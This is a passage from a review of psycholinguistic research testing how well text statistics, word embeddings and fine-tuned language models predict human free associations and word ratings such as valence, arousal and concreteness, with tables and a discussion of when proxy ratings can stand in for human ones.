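In *The Computation of Word Associations* (2002), Rapp tested the theory on 100 cues from the Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus. For each cue, a program collected the 20 words on either side of every occurrence in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of written and spoken British English. It then ranked these neighbours by a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is that two words occur together more often than chance predicts. A rare word seldom tops the ranking, because a few co-occurrences are weak evidence.

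The program's top-ranked word was also the most common human response for 27 of the 100 cues. The average participant gave the most common response to 28, so the program did about as well as one person.

| Cue | Most common human responses | Top-ranked words in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| cold | hot, ice, warm | hot, water, warm |
| green | grass, blue, red | red, blue, yellow |
| tobacco | smoke, cigarette, pipe | advertising, smoke, ban |
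| whiskey | drink, gin, bottle | drink, Jesse, bottle |

This is good evidence that contiguity explains part of what people say, since the program had no information about meaning. But doing about as well as one participant isn't enough to replace a norm, which reports the answers of a whole group. The average participant missed the most common response to 72 of the cues, and the program missed it for 73. Norms from a second group of 100 people would miss far fewer. Some of the program's errors also look like accidents of the corpus, such as *advertising* for *tobacco* and *Jesse* for *whiskey*.

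### Tests on the South Florida norms

Griffiths and colleagues compared latent semantic analysis (LSA) with their topic model in a larger test. They trained both on 37,651 excerpts from school and college reading and took 4,471 words from the South Florida norms. For each cue, they ranked the other 4,470 words by predicted association and looked up the rank of the first associate, the most common human response.

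The median position of the first associate was 18 for the topic model and 31 for LSA. Conditional probabilities computed directly from the documents two words shared, without compression, gave a median of 50.5. Random guessing would give about 2,235, so all three methods found a good deal of what people associate. The topic model ranked the first associate at the top for 16 percent of cues and LSA for 12 percent. Some mistakes came from words with very little data. *Buck* and *bumble*, for example, were each associated with *destruction* because of a single document.

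Nematzadeh and colleagues repeated the test ten years later with word2vec and GloVe, using three sizes of corpus. They tested skip-gram and the other version of word2vec, CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours. This table gives the median rank of the first associate among 3,951 candidates, ranked by conditional probability. Dashes mark combinations they could not test.

| Method | School and college texts (8 million words) | Wikipedia (3.9 billion) | Largest available vectors |
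|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, CBOW | 48 | 23 | 13 |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 26 | 21 | – |
| GloVe | 56 | 52 | 11 |
| Topic model | 23 | – | – |
| Counts of nearby words | 21 | 23 | – |

On the smallest corpus, simply counting nearby words did better than all the more elaborate methods. GloVe's improvement from 52 to 11 probably has little to do with the amount of text, because the better vectors came from about 6 billion words, only 50% more than Wikipedia. Nematzadeh and colleagues couldn't tune their own GloVe models because of an implementation error, and those models had 50 dimensions, while the ready-made ones had 300.

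A rank correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers and ignores their exact sizes. Across all the cue–response pairs in the test, the rank correlations between predicted and human strength ranged from .16 to .27. The large GloVe model produced the highest correlation when it used conditional probability instead of the cosine.

A method can thus rank the first associate 11th out of thousands and still correlate at only .27 with human strengths. A method does well on the ranking test by separating *hot* from thousands of words that have nothing to do with *cold*. The correlation covers only pairs that people produced, so it depends on distinguishing a response that 10 percent of people gave from one that 2 percent gave. Noise in the norms also limits the correlation, since 2 percent of 150 participants is only three people. Nematzadeh and colleagues did not estimate this limit, but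 it is probably well above .27.

Pooling the pairs also mixes cues that have one dominant response with cues that have many weak ones. In *Evaluation by Association*, Vulić, Kiela and Korhonen (2017) instead computed a correlation within each cue and averaged over nearly 5,000 cues. The best of their 14 models, a GloVe model with 300 dimensions, reached an average correlation of .34. Their topic model reached .23, and only two other models did worse. Even by this fairer measure, the models poorly estimated how common one response is relative to another.

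### Direction

Cosine similarity gives *keg–beer* and *beer–keg* the same score, but people answer *keg* with *beer* far more often than the reverse. Griffiths and colleagues found 45,063 pairs in which people had given at least one of the words in response to the other. In 38,744 of these (86 percent), including *keg–beer*, *meow–cat* and *cobra–snake*, people gave the response in one direction at least ten times as often as in the other.

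The 86 percent figure makes associations look more lopsided than they are, because it includes pairs that people produced in only one direction, for which the ratio is infinite. Most of the 38,744 pairs must be one-directional, since Nematzadeh and colleagues found only 7,096 pairs with responses in both directions in a slightly different part of the norms. Some of the missing responses are due to sample size. If 1 percent of people would answer a cue with a particular word, there is a 22 percent chance that none of 150 participants will.

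The topic model predicted the right direction for 80 percent of the lopsided pairs. Always guessing that the association is stronger from the rarer word to the more common one was right for 79 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. This similarity is to be expected, because the model's formula always makes the association stronger in that direction.

Nematzadeh and colleagues also examined the size of the asymmetry, using only pairs with responses in both directions. The ratio between the association strengths in the two directions correlated with the human ratio at .49 for the topic model, .48 for the best GloVe model and .20 for the best word2vec model. In the topic model, this ratio equals the ratio of the two words' frequencies, so the .49 mainly measures how far word frequency explains the direction of human associations.

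### The triangle inequality

Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. So if *asteroid* and *buckle* are both close to *belt*, they can't be far from each other. This caused an error in LSA. *Belt* was the 13th closest word to *asteroid*, and *buckle* was the 2nd closest to *belt*, so *buckle* came 41st for *asteroid*, ahead of *tail*, *impact* and *shower*.

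Such false associations are rare. Griffiths and colleagues found that LSA usually meets the constraint by keeping the words further apart, so it underestimates some true associations. People's associations often violate the constraint. At every threshold for the strength of the first two links, the norms contained many triples in which nobody had linked the first word to the third.

The topic model avoids the constraint by putting *belt* in two separate topics. Raw counts avoid it because each pair is counted separately, so the count for *asteroid–buckle* can be zero even when the counts for *asteroid–belt* and *belt–buckle* are large. Converting word2vec and GloVe scores into conditional probabilities made them directional but did not remove the constraint. Nematzadeh and colleagues still never found a weak third link when the first two were very strong.

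Raw counts cannot connect words that never appear together in the corpus. Most words in these tests were fairly common. Nematzadeh and colleagues suggested that compressed representations might do better on rare words but did not test this.

Spatial models also have trouble with words that people give in response to many cues. *Apple*, *orange* and *banana* should all be close to *fruit*, but a point on a line can be the nearest neighbour of only two others, and a point on a flat surface of only five. The limit is much looser with hundreds of dimensions, yet LSA still did badly. Griffiths and colleagues counted how many other words each word was linked to. LSA's counts correlated with those in the human norms at only .10, compared with .49 for the topic model's counts and .53 for word frequency alone.

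### Did contextual embeddings change the result?

The embeddings discussed so far give each word one fixed vector. BERT, a language model from 2018, computes a new vector for a word in every sentence, so *belt* can have one vector beside *asteroid* and another beside *buckle*. Rodriguez and Merlo (2020) tested BERT on the South Florida norms in *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*.

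BERT was much better at finding the first associate, which had a median rank of 4, or 3 when different forms of the same word were combined. The study compares this with a rank of 50.5 for a topic model, but that figure belongs to Griffiths and colleagues' raw counts, and the topic model's rank was 18. Context cannot explain the improvement, because this test used the vectors that BERT stores for words outside any sentence. Weaker associates remained hard to find, and the fifth most common response had a median rank of about 158 even with word forms combined.

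Rodriguez and Merlo tested the direction of associations by putting pairs of words into sentences such as "A is similar to B". People would rather say that North Korea is similar to China than the reverse, and BERT's vectors matched such preferences for 57 to 76 percent of 21 pairs of countries, depending on the sentence. The match did not extend to ordinary words. In the human norms, 63 percent of responses were more frequent than their cues, compared with 30 percent of the neighbours found using BERT's vectors.

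The vectors did break the triangle inequality. When Rodriguez and Merlo set a high threshold for counting two words as similar, BERT reproduced most of the human violations. The high threshold helps explain this result because it makes "no link" more likely, and "no link" was nearly always correct. People had made the third link in only 263 of the 12,664 triples. BERT also produced many third links that people did not.

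These tests date from 2002 to 2020. Researchers can now ask a language model for its associations directly, as in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024), or compare the model's answers with its internal vectors, as in *From Associations to Activations* (2026).

### Why people answer *banana* with *yellow*

Better methods may not help if the text lacks the information. De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models*, point out that *yellow* is a very strong associate of *banana* although the two words occur together relatively seldom. People write to inform each other, so they leave out what everyone knows, such as that most bananas are yellow. In free association they aren't trying to inform anyone and can name whatever comes to mind.

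Rapp's results for *green* may be another case. *Grass* was the most common human response, but it was not among the program's top five, perhaps because writers rarely mention that grass is green. Griffiths and colleagues noticed something similar with *rice*. Their models predicted sensible, related words but missed the properties that people find most obvious.

If this explanation is right, a larger corpus of the same kind would only measure the omission more precisely. De Deyne and colleagues also cite brain-imaging evidence that areas involved in imagery are active while people produce associations. Someone who pictures a banana can see that it is yellow without having read it. But they give no counts for *banana* and *yellow* and do not test the explanation directly. The explanation also applies mainly to direct co-occurrence. Methods that compare whole contexts can connect words that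 seldom appear together, so they may recover some of what writers leave out.

### Judgements of similarity

Free association is a demanding test for text statistics, because predicting a response means picking it out from every other word that might come to mind. Researchers can also ask people how similar or related two given words are. De Deyne and colleagues used such judgements to find out whether association norms contain information that text lacks.

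They compiled 2.16 billion words of film subtitles, fiction, news, web pages and simple encyclopedia articles. They computed positive PMI (PPMI) vectors from this text and trained word2vec on it. Their association data came from Small World of Words and covered 10,021 cues with 300 responses each. They also computed PPMI vectors from these responses, treating the responses to a cue like the neighbours of a word in text.

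Their fourth method also used indirect associations. It imagines a walker who starts at a word and moves from cue to response, choosing each step with a probability equal to its associative strength. If P is the table of strengths, the method adds up walks of every length:

I + αP + α²P² + α³P³ + …

Here I stands for staying at the starting word, P² contains the probabilities of all two-step routes, and so on. De Deyne and colleagues set α to .75, which gives longer routes less weight. In the South Florida example, the route from *ability* through *competence* to *capability* had a strength of .0048, so it would add .75² × .0048, or .0027, to the total. People had produced 92 associations for *tiger*, and the walk added about 559 more, including *zebra*, *cheetah* and *claws*. The method then converts the totals to PPMI and compares words by cosine.

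The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with human judgements in four of the eight data sets, and the mean correlation across all eight.

| Judgements | Text, counts | Text, word2vec | Associations, counts | Associations, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN (relatedness) | .75 | .79 | .85 | .87 |
| Radinsky (relatedness) | .75 | .78 | .74 | .79 |
| SimLex-999 (strict similarity) | .37 | .43 | .70 | .68 |
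| Remote triads | .65 | .52 | .62 | .74 |
| Mean of all eight | .67 | .69 | .78 | .82 |

The random walk over associations beat word2vec on every set, though only narrowly on Radinsky's. Much of the gap comes from SimLex-999 and the remote triads, a task in which people chose the most related pair from three nearly unrelated words, such as *cloud*, *tennis* and *surgeon*. Without these two sets, the means would be .77 for word2vec and .86 for the random walk.

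Asking for three responses may have made the association data unusually rich. When De Deyne and colleagues used only first responses, the mean for association counts fell from .78 to .67, no better than counts from text. The random walk fell only to .78, because indirect routes partly made up for the missing responses. Results were similar with the older one-response norms from South Florida and Edinburgh, where random walks reached .77 and .74, respectively, and plain counts reached .65 with both. A small association norm is therefore not automatically better than a large corpus, and its advantage depends on using the indirect links.

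The text-based methods might also have done worse because they had too little text. De Deyne and colleagues checked this with pretrained GloVe vectors. The mean correlation was .64 with 6 billion words of training text, .67 with 64 billion and .70 with 840 billion. Training on 140 times as much text raised the correlation by only .06, and GloVe still did much worse than the random walk, which used fewer than 300 responses per word.

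It is not surprising that one kind of human judgement about words predicts another. Associations may have done so well partly because people in both tasks consider words in isolation, with nothing to communicate. Still, the comparison shows that these text-based scores lack information that association norms contain, which matters to anyone who wants to replace the norms. The text itself may contain that information, and a better method might extract more of it.

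A model that does well on a similarity benchmark may still be a bad choice for estimating associations. Vulić and colleagues found almost no relation between how well models predicted the similarity ratings in SimLex-999 and how well they predicted free associations. Widening word2vec's context window improved its predictions of associations but worsened those of similarity.

### Ratings of association

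Text statistics predict people's ratings of association strength better than they predict the associations people produce. Hofmann and colleagues had just over 30 people in each of three studies rate 300 pairs of German nouns from 1 (not associated) to 7 (strongly associated). Their measure of direct co-occurrence explained 46, 37 and 40 percent of the variance in the mean ratings (correlations between .61 and .68). Skip-gram cosine similarity explained 55, 48 and 50 percent (correlations between .69 and .74).

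These correlations are far higher than the .27 for free association, but the task is also easier to predict. The pairs ranged from unrelated to closely related, whereas the correlations for free association covered only words that people had produced. Raters also did not have to choose one word over all others. Half of them saw each pair in the opposite order, so the average rating does not reflect the direction of an association, which a symmetric score cannot capture. The instructions also described association partly as relatedness of meaning, which is close to what embeddings measure.

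When Hofmann and colleagues entered several measures into the same analysis, only direct co-occurrence and the skip-gram cosine contributed in all three studies, so each explains some variance that the other does not. PPMI was much less dependable, explaining 41 percent of the variance in the first study and 6 percent in the second, for which the researchers had chosen pairs with positive PMI.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that researchers can use co-occurrence strength instead of "tediously collecting" associations from people. That seems reasonable for choosing separate lists of clearly associated and unassociated word pairs. It is risky for experiments that depend on the exact strength of each pair's association, because co-occurrence strength leaves more than half of the variance in the ratings unexplained. Some of that variance is noise in the ratings, but they do not report how much.

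People also gave higher association ratings to pairs of words that were both pleasant or both unpleasant, even after Hofmann and colleagues controlled for co-occurrence. This effect disappeared in two of the three studies once they added the other text-based measures, including the skip-gram cosine, which suggests that word embeddings already contain some information about how pleasant words are.

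## Do text statistics predict how people rate words?

Rating norms should be easier to replace than association norms, because an estimate has to match only one number per word. Researchers have tested ratings estimated from text since the early 2000s, mostly by extrapolating them from a word's nearest rated neighbours.

### Averaging a word's neighbours

Bestgen and Vincze used latent semantic analysis (LSA) to estimate ratings for 951 words from ANEW. Their estimates correlated with the human ratings at .71 for valence, .56 for arousal and .60 for dominance. On another set of norms, covering 1,703 words, the correlations were .79 for concreteness (whether a word refers to something people can perceive) and .70 for imagery (how easily it calls up a mental picture).

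The correlation for valence rose from .47 with the single nearest neighbour to .66 with five neighbours and .71 with 30. Adding more neighbours did not help. Turney and Littman's reference-word method reached .52 on the same test.

A correlation of .71 is good enough for some purposes, since experimenters often need only a list of clearly pleasant words and a list of clearly unpleasant ones. For valence, Bestgen and Vincze's estimates put 77 percent of all the words on the same side of the median as the human ratings did. Among words whose estimates were in the highest or lowest tenth, this rose to 97 percent. The figures for arousal were 71 and 88 percent.

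Some individual estimates were badly wrong, however. These are valence scores on ANEW's scale from 1 to 9:

| Word | Human rating | Estimate | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| innocent | 6.51 | 3.05 | its neighbours include *guilty*, *crime* and *jail* |
| debt | 2.22 | 5.62 | it occurs in similar contexts to *money* and *millionaire* |
| love | 8.72 | 5.71 | *hate* is its ninth-nearest neighbour |
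| treat | 7.36 | 3.42 | people rated the noun, but the corpus mostly has the verb |
| tragedy | 1.76 | 6.20 | the corpus often uses it for a kind of play |
| maggot | 2.06 | 4.40 | the corpus describes maggots in neutral scientific language |

The last three errors come from the choice of corpus or from words with two meanings, so a different corpus might fix them. The first three are more serious because they come from the method itself. Words on the same topic occur in similar contexts whether they are pleasant or not, and averaging over many neighbours only partly solves this.

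Sometimes the human ratings seem to be inaccurate. People gave *yucca* and *phaeton* (a type of carriage) low imagery ratings, presumably because many did not know the words, while the text-based estimates were high. When Bestgen and Vincze removed the least familiar 45 percent of words, the correlation for imagery rose from .70 to about .80. They suggest using large disagreements to find ratings that need checking. They also recommend using the estimates to pick candidate words for people to rate, rather than choosing experimental materials from the estimates alone.

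Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Reproducing affective norms with lexical co-occurrence statistics*, used far more text and ratings than Bestgen and Vincze. They computed positive PMI (PPMI) vectors from a Google collection of five-word sequences from web pages, and estimated ratings for about 2,300 ANEW words from the ratings of roughly 11,600 other words. Their estimates correlated with human ratings at .74 for valence, .57 for arousal and .62 for dominance, only slightly higher than Bestgen and Vincze's. In a later comparison by Mandera and colleagues, the best method used skip-gram embeddings and reached .69, .48 and .60 on the larger English norms.

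Recchia and Louwerse find that their estimates correlate with human ratings about as well as ratings from human groups that differ in gender, age, education or language correlate with each other. For arousal this is a low standard, because the groups' ratings correlated at only about .5. Each group's averages also come from only some of the raters, so they are noisier than the full norms.

### Text against free associations

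These studies leave open whether the estimates fall short because text lacks the information or because averaging neighbours is a crude method. In *Predicting Lexical Norms*, Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues (2018) separated these explanations by using the same method to estimate ratings for 2,831 Dutch words, once with similarities from text and once with similarities from people's free associations.

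The text was a corpus of 79 million words, mostly from newspapers, magazines and web pages. The researchers counted how often two words stood in a grammatical relation, such as subject and object, rather than how often they appeared in the same window of text. The associations came from the Dutch part of Small World of Words, in which more than 70,000 people responded to over 12,000 cues. For both datasets, the researchers applied PPMI, computed cosines between words, and averaged the ratings of each word's nearest neighbours. They tried different numbers of neighbours and reported the best result for each source.

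The middle columns of this table give the correlations with human ratings. The researchers also took the residuals, the part of the ratings that one source failed to predict, and tested how much of their variance the other source could explain. The last two columns give those results.

| Rating | Associations | Text | Associations' residuals explained by text | Text's residuals explained by associations |
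|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .91 | .78 | 2% | 22% |
| Arousal | .84 | .73 | 3% | 18% |
| Dominance | .84 | .66 | 2% | 26% |
| Age of acquisition | .71 | .64 | 8% | 17% |
| Concreteness | .87 | .87 | 6% | 6% |

Age of acquisition is the age at which people think they learned a word. Associations predicted this scale and the three affective ones better than text did, whatever the number of neighbours. For the affective scales, adding text to the associations barely improved the predictions, while adding associations to text improved them a good deal.

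For concreteness, by contrast, the two sources predicted the ratings equally well, and each explained some of what the other missed. The figures imply that a simple average of the two estimates would correlate with the ratings at about .90.

A larger corpus might have narrowed the gap, since 79 million words is small by current standards, but it probably would not have closed it. In De Deyne and colleagues' tests on similarity judgements, using far more text improved predictions only slightly.

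### Correcting for noisy ratings

Vankrunkelsven and colleagues then repeated the association part of the study in English. On 8,770 words, the estimates correlated with the human ratings at .86 for valence, .69 for arousal and .75 for dominance, all lower than in Dutch. But on the ANEW words, the correlations were .92, .74 and .83, much higher than the .71, .56 and .60 for Bestgen and Vincze's text-based estimates.

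The drop from Dutch to English need not mean that English associations are less informative. The Dutch norms had 64 raters per word and the English ones about 20. The reliability of the arousal ratings was .97 in Dutch but only .69 in English. Correcting for attenuation, which means dividing by the square root of the reliability, gives this for English arousal:

.69 / √.69 = .69 / .83 = .83

The correlation and the reliability are both .69 by coincidence. The corrected English figures were .91 for valence, .83 for arousal and .85 for dominance, almost the same as the corrected Dutch figures of .92, .85 and .86.

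This close match assumes that .69 is the reliability of the full English arousal norms. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues mark only the Dutch reliabilities as Spearman–Brown corrected. If the English figure is uncorrected, the full norms' reliability is about .82, and the correlation corrected for noise in the ratings is .76. Noise would still explain some of the difference between the languages, but not nearly all of it.

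### Do associations win because they come from people?

One objection to comparing text with associations is that associations may predict ratings partly because both are human reactions to the same word. In both tasks, people look at a single word and respond to it, so the tasks may share mental processes, such as retrieving memories. For example, if *funeral* makes people sad, that feeling could lead some to answer with *tears* and others to give the word a low valence rating.

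Vankrunkelsven and colleagues accept that shared processes may help, but doubt that they are the only reason associations predict ratings better than text does. They argue that if shared processes were the only reason, associations should also have done better on concreteness, where both sources reached a correlation of .87. Associations could have scored higher, since the concreteness ratings had a reliability of about .92, which allows a correlation of up to .96.

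This is a good reply to the claim that human data have an advantage on every scale, but it is weaker if the shared process is an emotional reaction. Feelings would link associations to ratings of valence, arousal and dominance but not concreteness, and associations had their largest advantage on the affective scales. The researchers explain the advantage by saying that associations contain information about feelings and mental images that text lacks. That explanation is hard to separate from the objection, because if feelings shape people's associations, the associations will contain information about feelings.

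Whichever explanation is right, researchers who use associations still need human data, because the associations have to be collected from people. Associations save effort mainly in languages that already have a large association norm, where the savings can be large. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Lexical Norms Using a Word Association Corpus*, Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues (2015) used associations, plus ratings of just 200 Dutch words, to estimate ratings for nearly 3,600 others. The estimates correlated with human ratings at .89 for valence, .76 for arousal and .77 for dominance.

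### Projecting objects onto property scales

Semantic projection requires only words for the two ends of a scale, not human ratings. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested it on 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or cities by danger. Most categories had 50 items, and 25 people rated the items in each combination.

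The median correlation between the projections and the ratings was .47, and the projections put 65 percent of pairs in the same order as people did, where guessing would give 50 percent. In 32 of the 52 combinations, both measures were better than chance. Results varied enormously between properties, and sometimes between categories for the same property:

| Property | Correlation with human ratings |
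|---|---|
| Gender | names .94, professions .92, sports .85, mythological creatures .82, clothing .81, animals .70 |
| Danger | weather .79, mythological creatures .72, cities .71, animals .60, professions .45, sports .38 |
| Size | mythological creatures .70, animals .67, US states .35, cities .14 |
| Intelligence | names .65, sports .61, professions .47, cities .18, US states .11, animals .08 |
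| Arousal | professions .52, sports .28, cities .00 |
| Cost | US states .02, clothing −.09, cities −.16 |

Projection also failed for the weight of animals (.07), their loudness (−.08), the speed of sports (.03) and whether a profession works indoors or outdoors (−.13). Disagreement between raters explains little of this, because the median split-half reliability was .94 and Grand and colleagues had dropped four combinations on which people hardly agreed.

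They suggest that some properties are harder to learn from text because people use many different words for them or seldom mention them in writing. They tested neither idea, and neither fits the result for weight very well. Large animals are usually heavy, so embeddings that can rank animals by size contain most of the information needed to rank them by weight. The problem may be the line between the adjectives, perhaps because words like *heavy* and *light* have so many other uses. A failed projection is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the text.

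The line also has to be defined by words at both ends. When Grand and colleagues projected items onto the words for only one end, such as *large*, *big* and *huge*, the median correlation fell to .06. The choice of embeddings mattered less, with a median of .47 for GloVe, .42 for BERT and .33 for word2vec.

These correlations are lower than most from extrapolation, but the test is harder because projection is not trained on ratings and has to order items within a category. On a mixed list of words, a method can score well by separating *holiday* from *cancer*, but on a list of animals it has to separate *dolphin* from *alligator*.

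### Models fine-tuned on ratings

A newer method, fine-tuning, takes a language model already trained on a large amount of text and continues its training on human ratings. Plisiecki and Sobieszek (2023), in *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks*, fine-tuned ERNIE 2.0, a transformer (the same type of neural network as BERT). They added an output for each rating scale and adjusted the whole model to reduce the difference between its outputs and people's average ratings. Unlike averaging neighbours, fine-tuning can change the model's representation of a word to fit the ratings.

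The table compares the English results. All four studies tested their estimates on words from ANEW, though not on exactly the same ones.

| Study | Source of the estimates | Rated words used | Test words | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestgen and Vincze | text, LSA | 950 | 951 | .71 | .56 | .60 |
| Recchia and Louwerse | text, PPMI | about 11,600 | about 2,300 | .74 | .57 | .62 |
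| Vankrunkelsven and colleagues | associations | 6,614 | 2,156 | .89 | .71 | .76 |
| Plisiecki and Sobieszek | fine-tuned transformer | 12,885 | 983 | .95 | .76 | .86 |

The transformer also reached correlations of .95 for concreteness and .85 for age of acquisition. Plisiecki (2025) includes this study in a doctoral thesis, *Words, Vectors, and Feelings*, and summarises the results as correlations of up to .95.

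Predictions of valence may have almost no room to improve. If the ratings of the test words have a reliability of about .91, as in the full English norms, even a perfect predictor of the true averages would be expected to correlate with those ratings at only √.91, or about .95.

These results suggest that much of the earlier shortfall came from the methods rather than the text. However, the transformer's advantage over associations is less general than the English figures suggest. Plisiecki and Sobieszek write that their model beats the association-based estimates even after those are corrected for noisy ratings, but for arousal its .76 is lower than the corrected .83. They also fine-tuned a Dutch model on the same norms Vankrunkelsven and colleagues used, and it reached .87 for valence, .80 for arousal and .75 for dominance. That is better than averaging neighbours from text, but worse than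 the .91, .84 and .84 from associations. The test words differed, though, and the Dutch model was trained on only about 3,400 rated words.

Fine-tuned models also learn from human judgements. The English model was trained on more than 11,000 rated words, and the French one started from a model that already classified toxic comments. Such models can pick up the raters' biases along with their knowledge of words. In another study in Plisiecki's thesis, a politician's gender and party explained up to 66 percent of the variance in the valence predicted by a Polish sentiment model. The thesis attributes this to the personal biases of the people who labelled the training texts.

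Another problem is that the test words come from published norms, which contain few long, rare or abstract words. Those are the words for which researchers most need estimates. Plisiecki and Sobieszek tested this in three ways:

- They trained a model only on concrete words and tested it on abstract ones. Valence and dominance were as accurate as on a random set of words, but arousal fell from .76 to .67 and age of acquisition from .86 to .71.
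- They tested the concreteness estimates on a much larger list, which included words that some people did not know. The correlation fell from .95 to about .88.
- They drew Polish words at random from those missing from the norms and collected new ratings, with 30 words for each scale. The correlation for valence fell from .93 to .70, while arousal only fell from .86 to .83 and dominance from .92 to .86.

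The figure of .70 is very uncertain because it is based on only 30 words, and its 95 percent confidence interval is .45 to .89. Averaged over five scales, the correlations fell by 11 percent. Plisiecki and Sobieszek conclude that the estimates can help researchers find candidate words, such as rare words that are neutral in valence but high in arousal. They advise against using the estimates as variables in studies of large corpora, where unusual words are common.

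### Which ratings are hard to predict?

Text predicts concreteness and valence well. Its record on arousal, dominance and age of acquisition is weaker, but the reasons differ.

Arousal looks hard to predict mainly because people disagree about it. In ANEW, the standard deviation of the ratings averaged 1.65 points for valence, 2.06 for dominance and 2.37 for arousal. Bestgen and Vincze's estimates were least accurate on the scales where people disagreed most. In Dutch, where the ratings were much more reliable, text-based predictions correlated with them at .73 for arousal, close to the .78 for valence.

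For dominance, the early English results may reflect nothing but pleasantness. Imbir (2015), in *Affective norms for 1,586 Polish words*, lists the correlation between valence and dominance in several sets of norms, and in ANEW it is .84. Suppose that a method picks up valence and nothing else. Its estimates should then correlate with dominance at roughly its correlation with valence multiplied by .84:

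Bestgen and Vincze: .71 × .84 = .60

Recchia and Louwerse: .74 × .84 = .62

They found exactly these correlations for dominance, so their results are no evidence that their estimates contained anything more than valence, although they may have.

The Dutch norms allow a better test, because valence and dominance correlate at only .27 in them. Imbir suggests that Dutch participants may understand the words differently. The scale may also matter, since it ran from weak or submissive to strong or dominant, which is closer to Osgood's potency than to a feeling of being in control. A method that picked up only valence would reach a correlation of about .21 (.78 × .27) with these dominance ratings, while predictions from text reached .66. Arousal correlates with dominance at .59 in the Dutch norms, but it cannot explain the result either, because even perfect knowledge of both valence and arousal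 would give a correlation of only about .65. Text therefore contains information about how strong or weak things are.

Age of acquisition was the hardest scale to predict from associations. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues suggest that it depends partly on aspects of language other than meaning. Children can learn words with similar meanings, such as *dog* and *canine*, years apart, so averaging the ratings of similar words is a poor way to estimate when people learned a given word.

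## Does a high correlation justify replacing the human ratings?

Psychologists usually collect word ratings to explain something else, such as how quickly people recognise words, or to sort words into groups for an experiment. Extrapolated ratings could correlate well with human ones and still be unsuitable for either use. Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert therefore tested both uses as well as accuracy in *How useful are corpus-based methods for extrapolating psycholinguistic variables?* (2015).

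### Testing the ratings in use

Mandera and colleagues compared two ways of turning word vectors into ratings. One averages the ratings of a word's nearest neighbours. The other, a random forest, builds many decision trees, each of which sorts words by a series of questions about the numbers in their vectors, and then averages the trees' predictions. They combined both methods with four kinds of vectors: latent semantic analysis (LSA), a topic model, skip-gram embeddings, and a model like the hyperspace analogue to language (HAL), which counts the words inside a small window as it moves through the text. Nearest neighbours with skip-gram vectors gave the most accurate ratings, with correlations between .48 and .69 for the three affective scales. Random forests, however, can more easily use other information about a word, such as its length.

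Mandera and colleagues first tested the usefulness of the extrapolated ratings by asking how much of people's performance in lexical decision these ratings could explain. In this task, people see a string of letters and press a button to indicate whether it is a real word. They respond faster to words they learned early in life. People's ratings of when they learned each word explain about 5 percent of the variance in response times, even after researchers account for word frequency and other variables. Mandera and colleagues then tested how precisely the extrapolated ratings could assign words to discrete categories.

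Mandera and colleagues found that at least some extrapolation methods may introduce artefacts, patterns produced by the method and not by the words. A researcher who used extrapolated ratings could reach different conclusions from one who used human ratings, so the two are not interchangeable. Mandera and colleagues concluded that extrapolated ratings may have limited practical use.

Their methods are now old, and fine-tuned transformers are far more accurate. But better accuracy only partly solves the problem.

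### What a correlation of .80 leaves open

Suppose that a proxy, such as a set of extrapolated ratings, correlates at .80 with human ratings and at .30 with an outcome, such as response time. The correlation between the human ratings and the outcome can then lie anywhere from −.33 to .81, although many people would guess something near .30.

To see why, put all three variables on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ratings and the outcome then each split into a part that the proxy predicts and a part that it misses:

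rating = .80 × proxy + .60 × (what the proxy misses in the ratings)

outcome = .30 × proxy + .95 × (what the proxy misses in the outcome)

The .60 is √(1 − .64) and the .95 is √(1 − .09), which keep the standard deviations at 1. If *c* is the correlation between the two missed parts, the human ratings correlate with the outcome at

.80 × .30 + √((1 − .64)(1 − .09)) × *c* = .24 + .57*c*

Neither of the two known correlations determines *c*, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

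| *c* | Correlation between human ratings and outcome |
|---|---|
| −1 | −.33 |
| −.42 | 0 |
| 0 | .24 |
| .24 | .38 |
| 1 | .81 |

The two ends of the table are logical limits, and real data will seldom come near them. The values in the middle are quite plausible. If the proxy is just the human ratings plus random noise, the ratings correlate .38 with the outcome, which is the standard correction for attenuation (.30/.80). If whatever the proxy misses in the ratings is unrelated to the outcome, the correlation is .24. A researcher who knows only the .80 and the .30 can't tell which of these applies, or whether the true correlation is zero.

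A correlation of .80 is realistic for current methods. Aeschbach and colleagues used fastText embeddings, which are trained on ordinary text, to predict a range of German word norms. The embeddings explained between 50 and 82 percent of the variance in individual norms and 67 percent on average, which is equivalent to a correlation of about .82.

A proxy is certain to correlate with an outcome in the same direction as the human ratings only if the squares of the two known correlations, proxy with ratings and ratings with outcome, add up to more than 1. If the ratings correlate with the outcome at .30, the proxy has to correlate with the ratings at more than √.91, or about .954. Plisiecki and Sobieszek's transformer reached .95 for English valence, which is just short of that and allows a correlation with the outcome anywhere from −.01 to .58. But much of what the model misses is probably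 noise in the human ratings, and there is no reason to expect that noise to be related to the outcome.

When one group of people stands in for another, a correlation of .80 between their ratings leaves the same range of possible correlations with response times. If the groups differ only by chance, though, their disagreements won't be related to response times, and the ordinary correction works. Bestgen and Vincze defended correlations of around .70 partly by precedent, since psychologists had accepted similar figures when they used adults' memories to estimate when children learn words. The precedent helps only if the errors are of a similar kind. Whether a substitute is suitable depends on what its errors are related to, which can't be determined from its correlation with human ratings.

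### How text gets into the errors

Word frequency is the most obvious possible confound. If a word's nearest neighbours tend to be about as common as the word itself, averaging their ratings will make the estimate partly reflect frequency. In an extreme case with invented numbers, the proxy is .8 times the human rating plus .6 times word frequency, and ratings and frequency are unrelated. The proxy then correlates with the ratings at .80. If response speed correlates at .50 with frequency and not at all with the ratings, the proxy will correlate with speed at .6 × .50, or .30. These figures are the same as in the earlier example, but here the human ratings are unrelated to the outcome.

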